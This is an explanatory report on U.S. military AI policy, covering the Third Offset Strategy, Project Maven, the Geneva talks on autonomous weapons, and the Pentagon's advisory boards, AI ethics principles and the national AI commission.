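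The Strategic Capabilities Office fit this approach well. Carter had created it in 2012, before Work's return, to find new uses for weapons the Pentagon already owned. Its budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. Its best-known success was adapting the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, so that it could also sink ships. The Navy needed such a weapon because its older anti-ship missile, the Harpoon, had less range than newer Russian and Chinese ones. The office also worked on converting B-52 bombers to launch weapons on behalf of other aircraft, and on artillery shells that were fast enough to hit incoming missiles and much cheaper than interceptors.

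The strategy came closest to Scharre's proposals in its swarm test. The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield* describes three F/A-18 fighters releasing 103 small Perdix drones from their flare dispensers over California in October 2016. The drones coordinated with one another without a person steering each one. The test showed that a large group could fly together, but it did not involve choosing targets to attack, and The Cipher Brief judged that the technology did not yet amount to lethal autonomous weapons.

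Carter also opened an office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), to buy from companies that did not usually sell to the military. It aimed to sign contracts in about 60 days. When Navy SEALs wanted better body armor for the first person through a door, the office instead found five engineers who built a small drone that could fly in and map the room. The contract was worth $1.5 million. Raj Shah, who ran the office, told RAND's historians that the main benefit of such projects was showing the Pentagon that it could buy things differently.

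Of the Third Offset projects, Project Maven has stayed in public memory the longest. On April 26, 2017, less than three months before he left office, Work signed a memo creating a team to apply AI to the military's drone video. Analysts could not keep up with the footage from the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and the team's software was meant to find useful intelligence in it quickly. Work and Brimley had described this data problem three years earlier. The directive's rules for autonomous weapons did not block the software because it did not fire anything.

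Maven also exposed a weakness in the plan to rely on commercial technology. After Google employees protested in 2018 against taking part in "the business of war", the company became reluctant to continue working on the project. But the Pentagon continued Maven. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that U.S. forces used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran.

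### Was it only a slogan?

Many people in the Pentagon thought they had heard similar promises before. In the 1990s and early 2000s, officials had promised a "Revolution in Military Affairs" and then "Transformation", and the Army had spent years on a set of networked vehicles called Future Combat Systems before the Pentagon canceled it. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* reported that a few critics saw the new strategy simply as an excuse for more defense spending. The sums involved in the projects above don't seem large enough to support that charge.

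Other critics asked how the technology would produce a lasting advantage. Grundman argued that the strategy lacked a central idea in *Pentagon's Offset Strategy Needs A Big Idea*. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, published in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Hasik (2018) wrote that the effort remained a technology strategy despite official denials. He did not find it obvious how autonomy and AI would offset anything, or that the United States would keep a lead in them. Nuclear weapons and stealth had come from secret government programs, while any country with a good software industry can work on AI.

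This is a strong objection to the strategy, and its proponents had raised it themselves. Work and Brimley predicted that rivals would soon be roughly equal in robotics, and Scharre warned that swarm technology would spread. They replied that the advantage would come from better tactics and organization, and Work kept saying that technology was never the final answer. But the strategy then depended on the services changing how they fought, which met the most resistance.

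Work coordinated the effort through the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, a group of about 15 to 20 senior officials that met every three months. A group of their deputies, the Breakfast Club, met twice a month. One of Work's aides estimated that at first about a third of the Breakfast Club believed in the strategy, another third came because they had orders to, and the rest were curious skeptics. Some leaders planned to wait until Work had left. In March 2015 Winnefeld told the senior panel that he had heard about this and that it was a mistake.

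The services held back partly because they feared that spending on new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Paul Selva, the Air Force general who succeeded Winnefeld, thought it fair to say that Work saw them as too focused on size. Jim McCarthy, a retired Navy officer who had worked on the strategy, answered that the Navy accepted its premises and was already developing longer-range missiles and unmanned vessels. But the Navy also had to maintain its existing fleet, he said, and could not modernize much more without giving up some missions or capabilities. Attitudes softened, partly because the Islamic State was using cheap drones effectively and partly because Carter came to a panel meeting to support Work.

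In *Pentagon Official Details Future Needs to Deter Threats* (2015), Work also acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" inside the department about whether it could protect a network of people and machines from cyberattack. He said that good design from the start, together with defenses that learn, made this possible, but he did not point to a system that had done it.

Supporters did not always agree on what the strategy was. Ben FitzGerald, who ran the technology program at CNAS, noted that Work had begun to describe several offset strategies, one for missile threats in Asia and others for Europe and the Middle East. FitzGerald considered this more realistic than hoping for a single solution, but harder to carry out. Nearly two years after Hagel's announcement, CSIS's *Assessing the Third Offset Strategy* (2016), the page for a day-long conference, still described an initiative that "seeks to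 identify" the next generation of military concepts and capabilities.

### The label disappears

The strategy survived the change of administration in January 2017, but Jim Mattis, President Trump's first defense secretary, soon stopped using its name. He told Selva that it was not a strategy. He saw it as a method for getting new capabilities, on which the Pentagon could then build strategies. He kept the Silicon Valley office, which became permanent in 2018.

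The bigger loss was Work, who left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, preferred routine processes to special panels. He chaired the senior panel only once, for a briefing on Maven and AI. Kathryn Harris, a Pentagon official who helped run the effort, believes the conversations after that meeting led to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018. The panel met for the last time that summer, and the Breakfast Club closed as well. Work later thought he should have kept one of the duller official names, because "Third Offset" had provoked unnecessary opposition.

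By then the Pentagon had adopted much of the thinking. The National Defense Strategy of January 2018 declared that competition between states, not terrorism, was the main U.S. national security concern. It called China a "strategic competitor", a phrase the Obama White House had resisted. It listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies and accepted that private companies were driving much of the innovation. Elbridge Colby, who worked on strategy at the Pentagon under Mattis, told the RAND historians that the document could not have existed without the Third Offset, but that it had a broader vision and put less weight on technology.

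Gentile and colleagues accept most of this. They conclude that the Third Offset produced no set of weapons that offset China's or Russia's during its short life, but that it changed how the Pentagon talked about both countries and about the technology industry. They concede that they cannot show a direct link to the 2018 document and that the shift might have happened anyway. Russia's war in Ukraine and China's military growth were pushing officials toward the same conclusions, and most of the people who credit Work had worked with him. The case is stronger for the narrower ideas about AI, because Work signed the memo that began Maven and created the panel that oversaw it.

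## Why did U.S. policy settle on human judgment and not a ban?

The 2012 directive used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", dates from 2013, when Article 36, a British campaign group, used it in a report on British policy. That phrase became a major theme when governments first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, but by then the American delegates already had a policy to defend.

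The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The two phrases can produce different rules. Control concerns what a person can do about a particular weapon or attack, while judgment concerns the decision to use force, which someone may make hours earlier. A treaty that required control over each target would rule out the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, because its operators do not choose which radar it hits. The directive's wording would allow the Harpy if senior officials approved it.

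### What CNAS thought control required

CNAS joined the debate through its Ethical Autonomy project, which the MacArthur Foundation funded. Scharre and Horowitz did most of the project's writing. An early project brief, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler's *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (2014), framed the issue as "the appropriate level of human control", taking "appropriate" from U.S. policy and "control" from advocates of a ban.

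In their February 2015 primer, Scharre and Horowitz tried to sort out what people meant by autonomy. Some meant that a machine works without supervision, others that it is complex, and others that it does a job people used to do. These can vary independently. A toaster and a land mine are both simple devices that run without supervision, but the mine is dangerous because of its task.

Scharre and Horowitz also argued that armed forces had delegated parts of an attack to machines for over seventy years. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 meters and then steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it only at ships they had already found, so the torpedo corrected their aim but did not choose their targets. Scharre and Horowitz thought guided weapons had given people "greater, not lesser, control over the use of force", because a crew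 could hit one building where earlier air forces had bombed whole cities.

A month later, Horowitz and Scharre examined the campaigners' phrase in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They found that some people saw meaningful control as a way of designing weapons so that soldiers could obey existing law. Others saw it as a new legal principle that would make a weapon illegal if it lacked such control, even if soldiers could use it without breaking any current rule. Horowitz and Scharre didn't choose between these views. They insisted that a definition had to fit the way armed forces fight, so they rejected a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a quick way to call off any attack. They replied that nobody has had full awareness of the target area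 since at least the catapult, and that a thrown rock can't be called back.

Their own definition had three parts:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have the training to control it.

A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range meets this standard, even though the pilot knows about the target only through sensors and computers, but a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not meet it.

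The definition is sensible, but Horowitz and Scharre derived it from the weapons that armed forces already use, so current practice meets it almost automatically. They also left open where in the chain of command humans had to exercise control. Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack. If it is enough for a senior commander to set the rules of engagement, nearly any autonomous weapon could qualify. Most of the disagreement between the Pentagon and the campaigners is about the level at which humans must exercise control.

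CNAS repeated the three parts in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), a primer for delegates in Geneva, but in a statement to the April 2015 meeting CNAS (2015) took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept. In contrast, Groves (2015) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative institute in Washington, urged the U.S. delegation to oppose any new protocol in *U.N. Conference Debating a Ban on Autonomous Weapons* and complained that the delegation had been "non-committal".

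### One flaw across a whole fleet

The CNAS project's most original argument was about accidents. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) set aside law and ethics and asked how much damage an autonomous weapon that usually works properly could do when it fails. The damage depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long a person takes to notice the fault and stop it.

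He compared four radar-seeking weapons, two of them hypothetical. All four could have the same seeker and the same fault of mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

- The HARM, a U.S. missile, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that the crew has chosen. Only something close to that radar is at risk, and a crew that sees a missile go wrong can stop firing.
- The Harpy searches a wide area for hours, so it is likelier to come across a wrong target. It can hit only one, but the crew may be unable to recall others already in the air.
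- A drone that finds radars and asks a person before each shot might hit one wrong target before its controller stops it.
- The same drone without the person could go on attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, perhaps across thousands of miles.

Identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. People make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Scharre called this variety among people an "inherent resilience against mass failures".

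A weapon can be more accurate than a soldier on average and still carry a greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of shooting at the wrong target, so that on average one of them does. Now suppose 1,000 identical machines share a flaw that has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing. The machines make a tenth as many mistakes on average, but when the flaw appears, all 1,000 fire at the wrong targets.

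Scharre was especially worried about flaws in neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. Researchers had shown that one such program mistook images that looked like static for animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Operators cannot plan for errors like these because no person would think of them.

He also warned that an autonomous weapon could in effect start a war without malfunctioning. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to attack, but a military might send a reusable armed drone to patrol during a crisis, before anyone had decided to fight, and the drone might find a legitimate target and fire.

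Scharre wanted militaries to weigh the risk of such weapons against the military benefit, and to combine people and machines whenever possible. He did not conclude that governments should ban the weapons. But his argument depends on people using their own judgment. If one faulty program recommends targets to hundreds of operators who approve them without much thought, the operators will all make the same mistakes, just as the machines would. The Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted their computers, show that this can happen with a person in the loop.

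In a briefing for Congress, the Congressional Research Service (2020) quoted Scharre's list of possible causes of failure, from hacking to "simple malfunctions or software errors", as a reason for concern about autonomous weapons.

### The case for a ban

Campaigners for a ban shared Scharre's concern about accidents, but most of their objections would apply to a weapon that worked perfectly.

The first concern was accountability. If a fault causes an autonomous weapon to hit the wrong people, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the operator did not choose those people and the programmers did not intend to harm them. Horowitz and Scharre took this concern seriously and cited the Patriot shootdowns as a real example.

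Another objection concerns the moral weight of killing. Before an attack, someone has to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain, and some critics held that a person should do this even if a machine could do it lawfully. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigned against the weapons, argued that the human dignity protected by the Geneva Conventions already implied this requirement. He said earlier treaties had not spelled it out because nobody had been able to use force without direct human control.

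Others in Geneva warned that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers were at risk, or that a machine would never spare an enemy whom the law allowed it to kill. Some relied on the Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, under which the principles of humanity and the "dictates of the public conscience" still protect people where no specific rule applies. They argued that a machine that decides to kill violates both.

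Human Rights Watch (2018) told the UN's expert group that virtually all states agreed that people must keep control over the use of force, whatever adjective they used to describe that control, and that this agreement was enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

That overstated how close the governments were. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law at the same session. China said it favored a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them.

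### Why the U.S. delegation rejected "control"

At first the American delegates mostly asked for time. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), Michael Meier called it premature to decide where the talks should lead and stressed that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" lethal autonomous weapons. Meier delivered the U.S. opening statement again the next year, and in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) he called the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" subjective and hard to understand. He preferred the directive's phrase because people shape a weapon's behavior throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack.

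"Appropriate" human judgment is no less subjective than "meaningful" human control. In 2016 Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 6*, a campaigners' newsletter on the talks, pointed out that the United States had not made clear how much judgment an attack required. But the American phrase has a practical advantage for the Pentagon because it does not presuppose that a person picks the target. The delegation's list of ways to use autonomous functions in the *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) included attacks on targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

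In *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), the U.S. Delegation to the CCW argued that a weapon is lawful unless some rule prohibits it, and that the Martens Clause is a fallback for cases without a specific rule, not a ban on any particular weapon. The delegates accepted that the clause was relevant to ethics, but wanted to distinguish what is illegal from what is morally undesirable. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), they told the expert group that the law of war contains no requirement for human control "as such".

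The U.S. delegates also made a humanitarian case, in a separate paper called *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018). They argued that weapons had become more precise over time and that autonomy might continue the trend. In 2015 they had suggested that autonomous weapons could save lives by making governments more willing to send peacekeepers. Campaigners for a ban also thought these weapons would make governments more willing to send forces, but they objected that this would lower the threshold for war. The delegates answered the objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity by saying that war violates it whatever the weapon.

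The United States combined most of these points in its August 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, under the heading "The Misplaced Focus of 'Human Control'". The delegates wrote that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself", and that what matters is whether force does what the commander intends. An autonomous weapon that can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex is comparable to artillery fire on the same complex. But a strike on a target a commander has approved can still be unintended, for example if the two sides agree on a ceasefire before the weapon arrives.

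They denied that there was an accountability gap, because machines are not moral agents and the people who use them stay responsible. This is a good answer when a commander sends a weapon somewhere it should not go, but a weaker one when a weapon fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. The paper also mentions the Patriot shootdowns, but as evidence that better training can prevent mistakes.

Finally, they argued that any new international standard might soon be obsolete because the technology was changing so fast. That is a reasonable objection to a ban on machines below some level of accuracy, but a much less convincing one to a rule about people. CNAS had made this distinction two years earlier in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), arguing that bans based on today's technology "make little sense" but that people's legal duties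 do not change when the technology does. CNAS therefore asked governments which decisions they would still want people to make if they had every technology they could imagine.

### Did the delegates borrow from CNAS?

Some passages in the 2018 U.S. paper closely resemble what Scharre and Horowitz published in 2015. In their primer on meaningful control, they wrote that a pilot who fires on sensor data is "not merely pushing a button reflexively when a light goes on". The U.S. delegates wrote that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment. They also wrote that smart weapons had "increased the degree of control that States exercise", much as the February primer had claimed. Both texts mention the Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

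None of this proves that the delegation borrowed from think tanks. Its footnotes cite Pentagon documents, treaties and court opinions, but no think tank papers. Horowitz and Scharre took the button example from Asaro and Article 36, so the delegates may have picked it up from campaigners. The collision-avoidance system is an obvious example to anyone who knows the Air Force, and they could have thought of it on their own.

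The delegates and the CNAS authors also had contacts in common. Meier and CNAS both spoke at the opening of the April 2016 meeting. Two years later, according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018), Scharre gave a talk in Geneva on "The role of human judgment in war" at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots organized. The U.S. paper followed four months later. The timing suggests that CNAS may have influenced the paper, but "judgment" had been the Pentagon's word since 2012, and Scharre had led the group that wrote it into the directive. The ideas could easily have gone from the Pentagon to CNAS and back.

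CNAS and the U.S. delegates disagreed about the term "meaningful human control." CNAS tried to give it a workable definition, and said in 2016 that human involvement was essential whichever adjective governments chose. The delegates wanted to drop the word "control." Official policy was therefore further from the campaigners' position than CNAS's was, and the United States kept to it through three administrations. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, also rejected a ban.

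### What other governments wanted to call it

By 2025 many governments had moved to a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists Britain, Germany, Australia and the International Committee of the Red Cross among its supporters. Austria and Belgium also supported it but would have preferred to include "meaningful". The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the phrase. The Russian delegates found it subjective, which was also Meier's view of "meaningful human control". The American delegates said that it was new and that the law of war did not require it.

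The phrase contains both "judgment", the American word, and "control", the campaigners' word, so what the United States objected to was adding "control". Britain had rejected negotiations on new law in 2018, and its position shows that the choice of wording is a separate question from whether to negotiate a treaty.

The wording of NATO's 2021 AI strategy is closer to Washington's. It calls for appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. That wording covers all military uses of AI, including logistics software, and does not specify what a person must decide before a weapon fires.

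In September 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair kept revising. They were asking for a binding process more than for particular wording. That year, 156 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution that asked the CCW's members to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation".

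### The American alternative to a treaty

While the treaty talks dragged on, the State Department offered governments a declaration they could sign without a treaty. It presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. Three weeks earlier, the Pentagon had reissued its directive and kept the phrase about judgment, which campaigners criticized. The State Department revised the declaration that November.

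The declaration covers military AI in general. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train personnel, test systems throughout their service lives, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Much of this resembles the directive. The declaration prohibits no weapon and has no means of enforcement. The February version also included a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

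By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the U.S.-led declaration on military AI, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China and Russia had not. Endorsing it did not commit a government to the American view of a treaty, and Austria, a leading advocate of binding rules, endorsed it too. The declaration probably did more to spread Pentagon-style testing and review among friendly countries than to restrain rivals.

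Its standing in late 2026 is unclear. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn it, but a voluntary text needs a government to promote it, and the Trump administration has focused on adopting military AI faster.

### The talks after November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly during 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organization that follows the talks, reported that the number of states wanting to negotiate from the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March session. In August, Stop Killer Robots argued in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that autonomous weapons were already in use in Ukraine, which made it harder to treat them as a future problem. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

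The CCW's members met in November to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting.

The UN arms conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blamed only Russia. Under the consensus rule, either country could have blocked the mandate, so the American position might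 not have been decisive.

The CCW's expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an "instrument". Governments will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control. Until at least the end of 2028, the CCW is therefore unlikely to impose a stricter standard on the United States than the Pentagon's own.

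## What did official advisory boards and commissions add?

The Pentagon also got advice from bodies that the government had created. The Defense Science Board studied autonomy in 2012 and again in 2016. The Defense Innovation Board proposed ethical principles for military AI in 2019, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) delivered its final report in 2021.

Advisory boards and commissions recruit many of the same people as think tanks. Unlike think tanks, which choose their own subjects, advisory boards usually get their questions from the Pentagon, whose staff support their work. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires such boards to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes. Members can see classified material, and Pentagon security reviewers cleared the Defense Science Board's 2016 study before its release.

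### The Defense Science Board wanted more autonomy

The Defense Science Board is the oldest of the three. Zenko, in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, dates its influence on military technology to the late 1950s. Roboticist Robin Murphy and engineer James Shields chaired the board's first task force on autonomy. The Pentagon's instructions to the task force, listed in their 2012 report, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, included finding opportunities for "more aggressive application of autonomy". The board's enthusiasm for autonomy therefore partly reflected its instructions.

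The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concluded that the military was underusing technology that already worked, such as automatic takeoff and landing. The services had rushed unmanned systems to Iraq and Afghanistan before working out how to use them, and troops often first learned to operate them in combat. The systems had also bypassed formal testing, so testers had no practice in certifying autonomy. Many operators did not trust the machines to work as intended in every situation.

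The most original recommendation was to stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy". Engineers had drawn up many such scales, running from full human control to full independence. The task force objected that one system can be at several levels at the same time, for example if a drone flies itself while a person runs its camera. It also thought the scales drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It wanted designers to answer three questions instead:

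- Which tasks do the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander each hand over to a computer?
- How does that division change during a mission, for example when the weather turns or a new target appears?
- What does the design give up? Software tuned for expected situations, for instance, may fail badly in unexpected ones.

The task force linked such brittle designs to friendly fire deaths, citing a study of the Patriot shootdowns. The board finished this report four months before the 2012 directive came out, so some Pentagon advisers had the shootdowns in mind while officials were drafting it.

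Pentagon researchers took up the framework, at least on paper. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for industry, began with the task force's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework. Jon Bornstein led the Pentagon's working group on autonomy research and was also an executive secretary of the board's next study.

### The 2016 study and the problem of trust

The Pentagon ordered that study in November 2014, the same month Hagel announced what became the Third Offset Strategy. Its members included people from Amazon, Google, IBM, Boeing and Lockheed, as well as Paul Kaminski, who had given Work the idea of an "offset", and James Miller, who had been the Pentagon's policy chief when the 2012 directive came out. Scharre, by then at CNAS, briefed the group at its first listed session, and Work and Kendall briefed it a month later. P. W. Singer, who wrote *Wired for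 War*, also spoke. Such briefings are one of the more direct ways for outsiders to reach the Pentagon's advisers, but the list of speakers does not show whose arguments the members accepted.

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) made 26 recommendations: eleven for the whole department, ten for experiments and five for harder research problems. The experiments ranged from planning supplies to hunting for sea mines. The study's main theme was trust, which meant both building reliable machines and helping people tell when a machine was outside the conditions it could handle. Operators will misuse a machine they trust too much and won't use one they trust too little.

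Machines that learn are harder to test because they can change after testers have approved them. The board wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, with "red teams" of independent experts attacking the design at every stage. It also wanted modular software, so that engineers could upgrade one part without retesting the whole system. That advice is in tension with the 2012 directive, which required regression tests after any change. Retesting everything after each update would make updates very slow, but a small change in one module can break another.

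The board correctly wrote that the directive placed "no proscriptions" on developing lethal autonomous weapons and only required a more rigorous review. It proposed one such weapon, a minefield of lethal undersea drones that the Navy and the research agency DARPA would create as an experiment. The board imagined a network of these drones that could blockade an area and tell fishing boats from warships. Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War* pointed out that this was the only recommendation that involved a robot making a deadly decision. Because the directive exempted mines, the Pentagon would have had to decide whether the exemption covered drones that move and choose among ships.

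The board treated public opposition mainly as a communications problem. It advised each program to plan how to explain its safety measures and suggested learning from the Army's experience destroying chemical weapons, which had also worried the public. It did not answer the campaigners' moral objections.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”*, the board did not examine catastrophic failures in depth. Scharre examined them in his 2016 paper on operational risk, but the board had finished collecting information the previous August.

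The 2016 study also suggests that the Pentagon had not acted on much of the earlier one. The second task force repeated the first's request, made four years earlier, for new ways to test autonomy. It found that progress from remote control to real autonomy had been slow and that the department had not yet done the research needed to overcome the main obstacles.

### Five principles, and what the Pentagon changed

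The Defense Innovation Board was newer and closer to Silicon Valley. Carter created it in 2016, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), Defense Secretary Mattis asked the board for ethical principles after about 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven. The Pentagon needed the industry's engineers and wanted to show them that it took ethics seriously.

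The board spent 15 months on the project. It held two public listening sessions at universities, three closed discussions with experts and a classified session to test the draft against intelligence on how armed forces might use AI. It heard from more than 100 experts, including retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists, and received almost 200 pages of public comments. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, asked for human control over all weapons and for autonomous systems to shut down automatically if they lost contact with their operators.

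The Defense Innovation Board voted on the draft at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. According to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'". The draft required a way to "disengage or deactivate" a system that showed unintended behavior, but did not specify whether a person or the system itself should do it. Klare reports that some members thought this left too much to chance, so they added the words "human or automated", which covered both. The members then voted unanimously in favor. Members of the public could comment after the vote for two minutes each, but the rules did not allow board members to reply.

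Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the Defense Innovation Board's principles, with some changes, on February 24, 2020. The table compares the board's text, from *AI Principles*, with the official text, from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Principle | What the board proposed | What the Pentagon adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" use appropriate levels of judgment and remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | "DoD personnel" use appropriate levels of judgment "and care"; no mention of outcomes |
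| Equitable | Take steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Take steps to "minimize" unintended bias; no mention of harm |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand how systems work, with methods that others can audit | "Relevant personnel" understand them; otherwise almost the same |
| Reliable | Systems have a defined domain of use, and testers check their safety, security and robustness throughout their lives | Almost the same, with "effectiveness" in place of "robustness" |
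| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut them down if they show "escalatory or other behavior" | Systems can detect and avoid "unintended consequences", and the Pentagon can shut them down; "human or automated" and "escalatory" are gone |

Some of the changes made the principles stronger. The board's "should" became "will" in the final version, and "relevant personnel" can include operators and commanders as well as engineers. But the Pentagon also removed "outcomes," which matters because campaigners were worried about who answers for the result. It also removed, without explanation, the words the board had added after its longest argument about safety. The new sentence is loose enough to allow either kind of switch.

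The first principle echoes the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Because the principles cover every military use of AI, including logistics and drone video analysis, they extended the Pentagon's preferred standard from weapons to software such as Maven.

Critics made the same complaint about the principles as they had about the directive. In PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman feared that the project was partly "ethics-washing", because people could interpret "appropriate" in many ways. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, answered that the wording was deliberately broad because specific limits could become outdated and constrain soldiers. He added that the principles were helping to win back the technology industry. The PBS report also repeated the common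 error that the 2012 directive required humans to be in control of automated weapons.

The board had added twelve recommendations for putting the principles into practice, including a committee of senior officials under the deputy secretary, a ranking of AI uses by risk, and an annual conference on AI safety. In its announcement, the Pentagon assigned coordination to Shanahan's center and did not mention a senior committee. Schmidt told the audience at Georgetown that the board had played "a little bit of a role" in suggesting that center, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. An official who had worked on the Third Offset credited a briefing inside the Pentagon, though both accounts could be right.

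The principles came with no approval process, so at first they depended on officials choosing to apply them. They still survived a change of administration. *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), a U.S. Department of Defense memo to the Pentagon's senior leaders, reaffirmed them that May, and officials wrote them into the directive in 2023. Few outside proposals on military AI can be traced so clearly into official text, although this one began with a request from the defense secretary.

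### The commission that Congress created

Congress set up the NSCAI in the defense policy law for fiscal 2019, and congressional leaders picked most of its 15 members. Schmidt chaired the commission and, for much of the period, also led the Defense Innovation Board. Work, who had left the Pentagon in 2017, was vice chairman. The other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google.

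In their March 2021 final report, the commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They thought governments would struggle to define the weapons and to verify that others had given them up, and they expected Russia and China to break any promise to do so. They concluded that forces could use such weapons lawfully if the weapons were properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorized their use. They also considered the Pentagon's existing procedures good enough to ensure this, in effect endorsing the directive.

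At a public meeting that January, Work had gone further, arguing that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than people and that there was a "moral imperative" to at least pursue the idea. Whether they would make fewer mistakes is a reasonable hypothesis to test, but it concerns average accuracy and does not address the fleet-wide failures that worried Scharre.

The commissioners saw a danger that AI-enabled weapons could escalate a crisis by accident. They asked the government to state publicly that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. They also wanted talks with both countries about crisis stability, international standards for developing and testing autonomous weapons, and research on how to verify any future agreement.

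The nuclear recommendation is the easiest to trace into policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made public the U.S. commitment to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. But the commissioners had described this as existing U.S. policy, so at most they helped get it written down. The 2023 political declaration on military AI also resembles the standards they had asked for, but the State Department had been arguing for voluntary norms for years. The government did not adopt some of their larger ideas, including a White House technology council under the vice president and a new academy to train digital experts for the civil service.

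The commission's membership drew objections because several commissioners came from companies that sold, or hoped to sell, cloud computing and AI to the government, and they were recommending that the government buy more AI. They were chosen because people who had built AI on a large scale were hard to find outside such companies, but they still had a conflict of interest.

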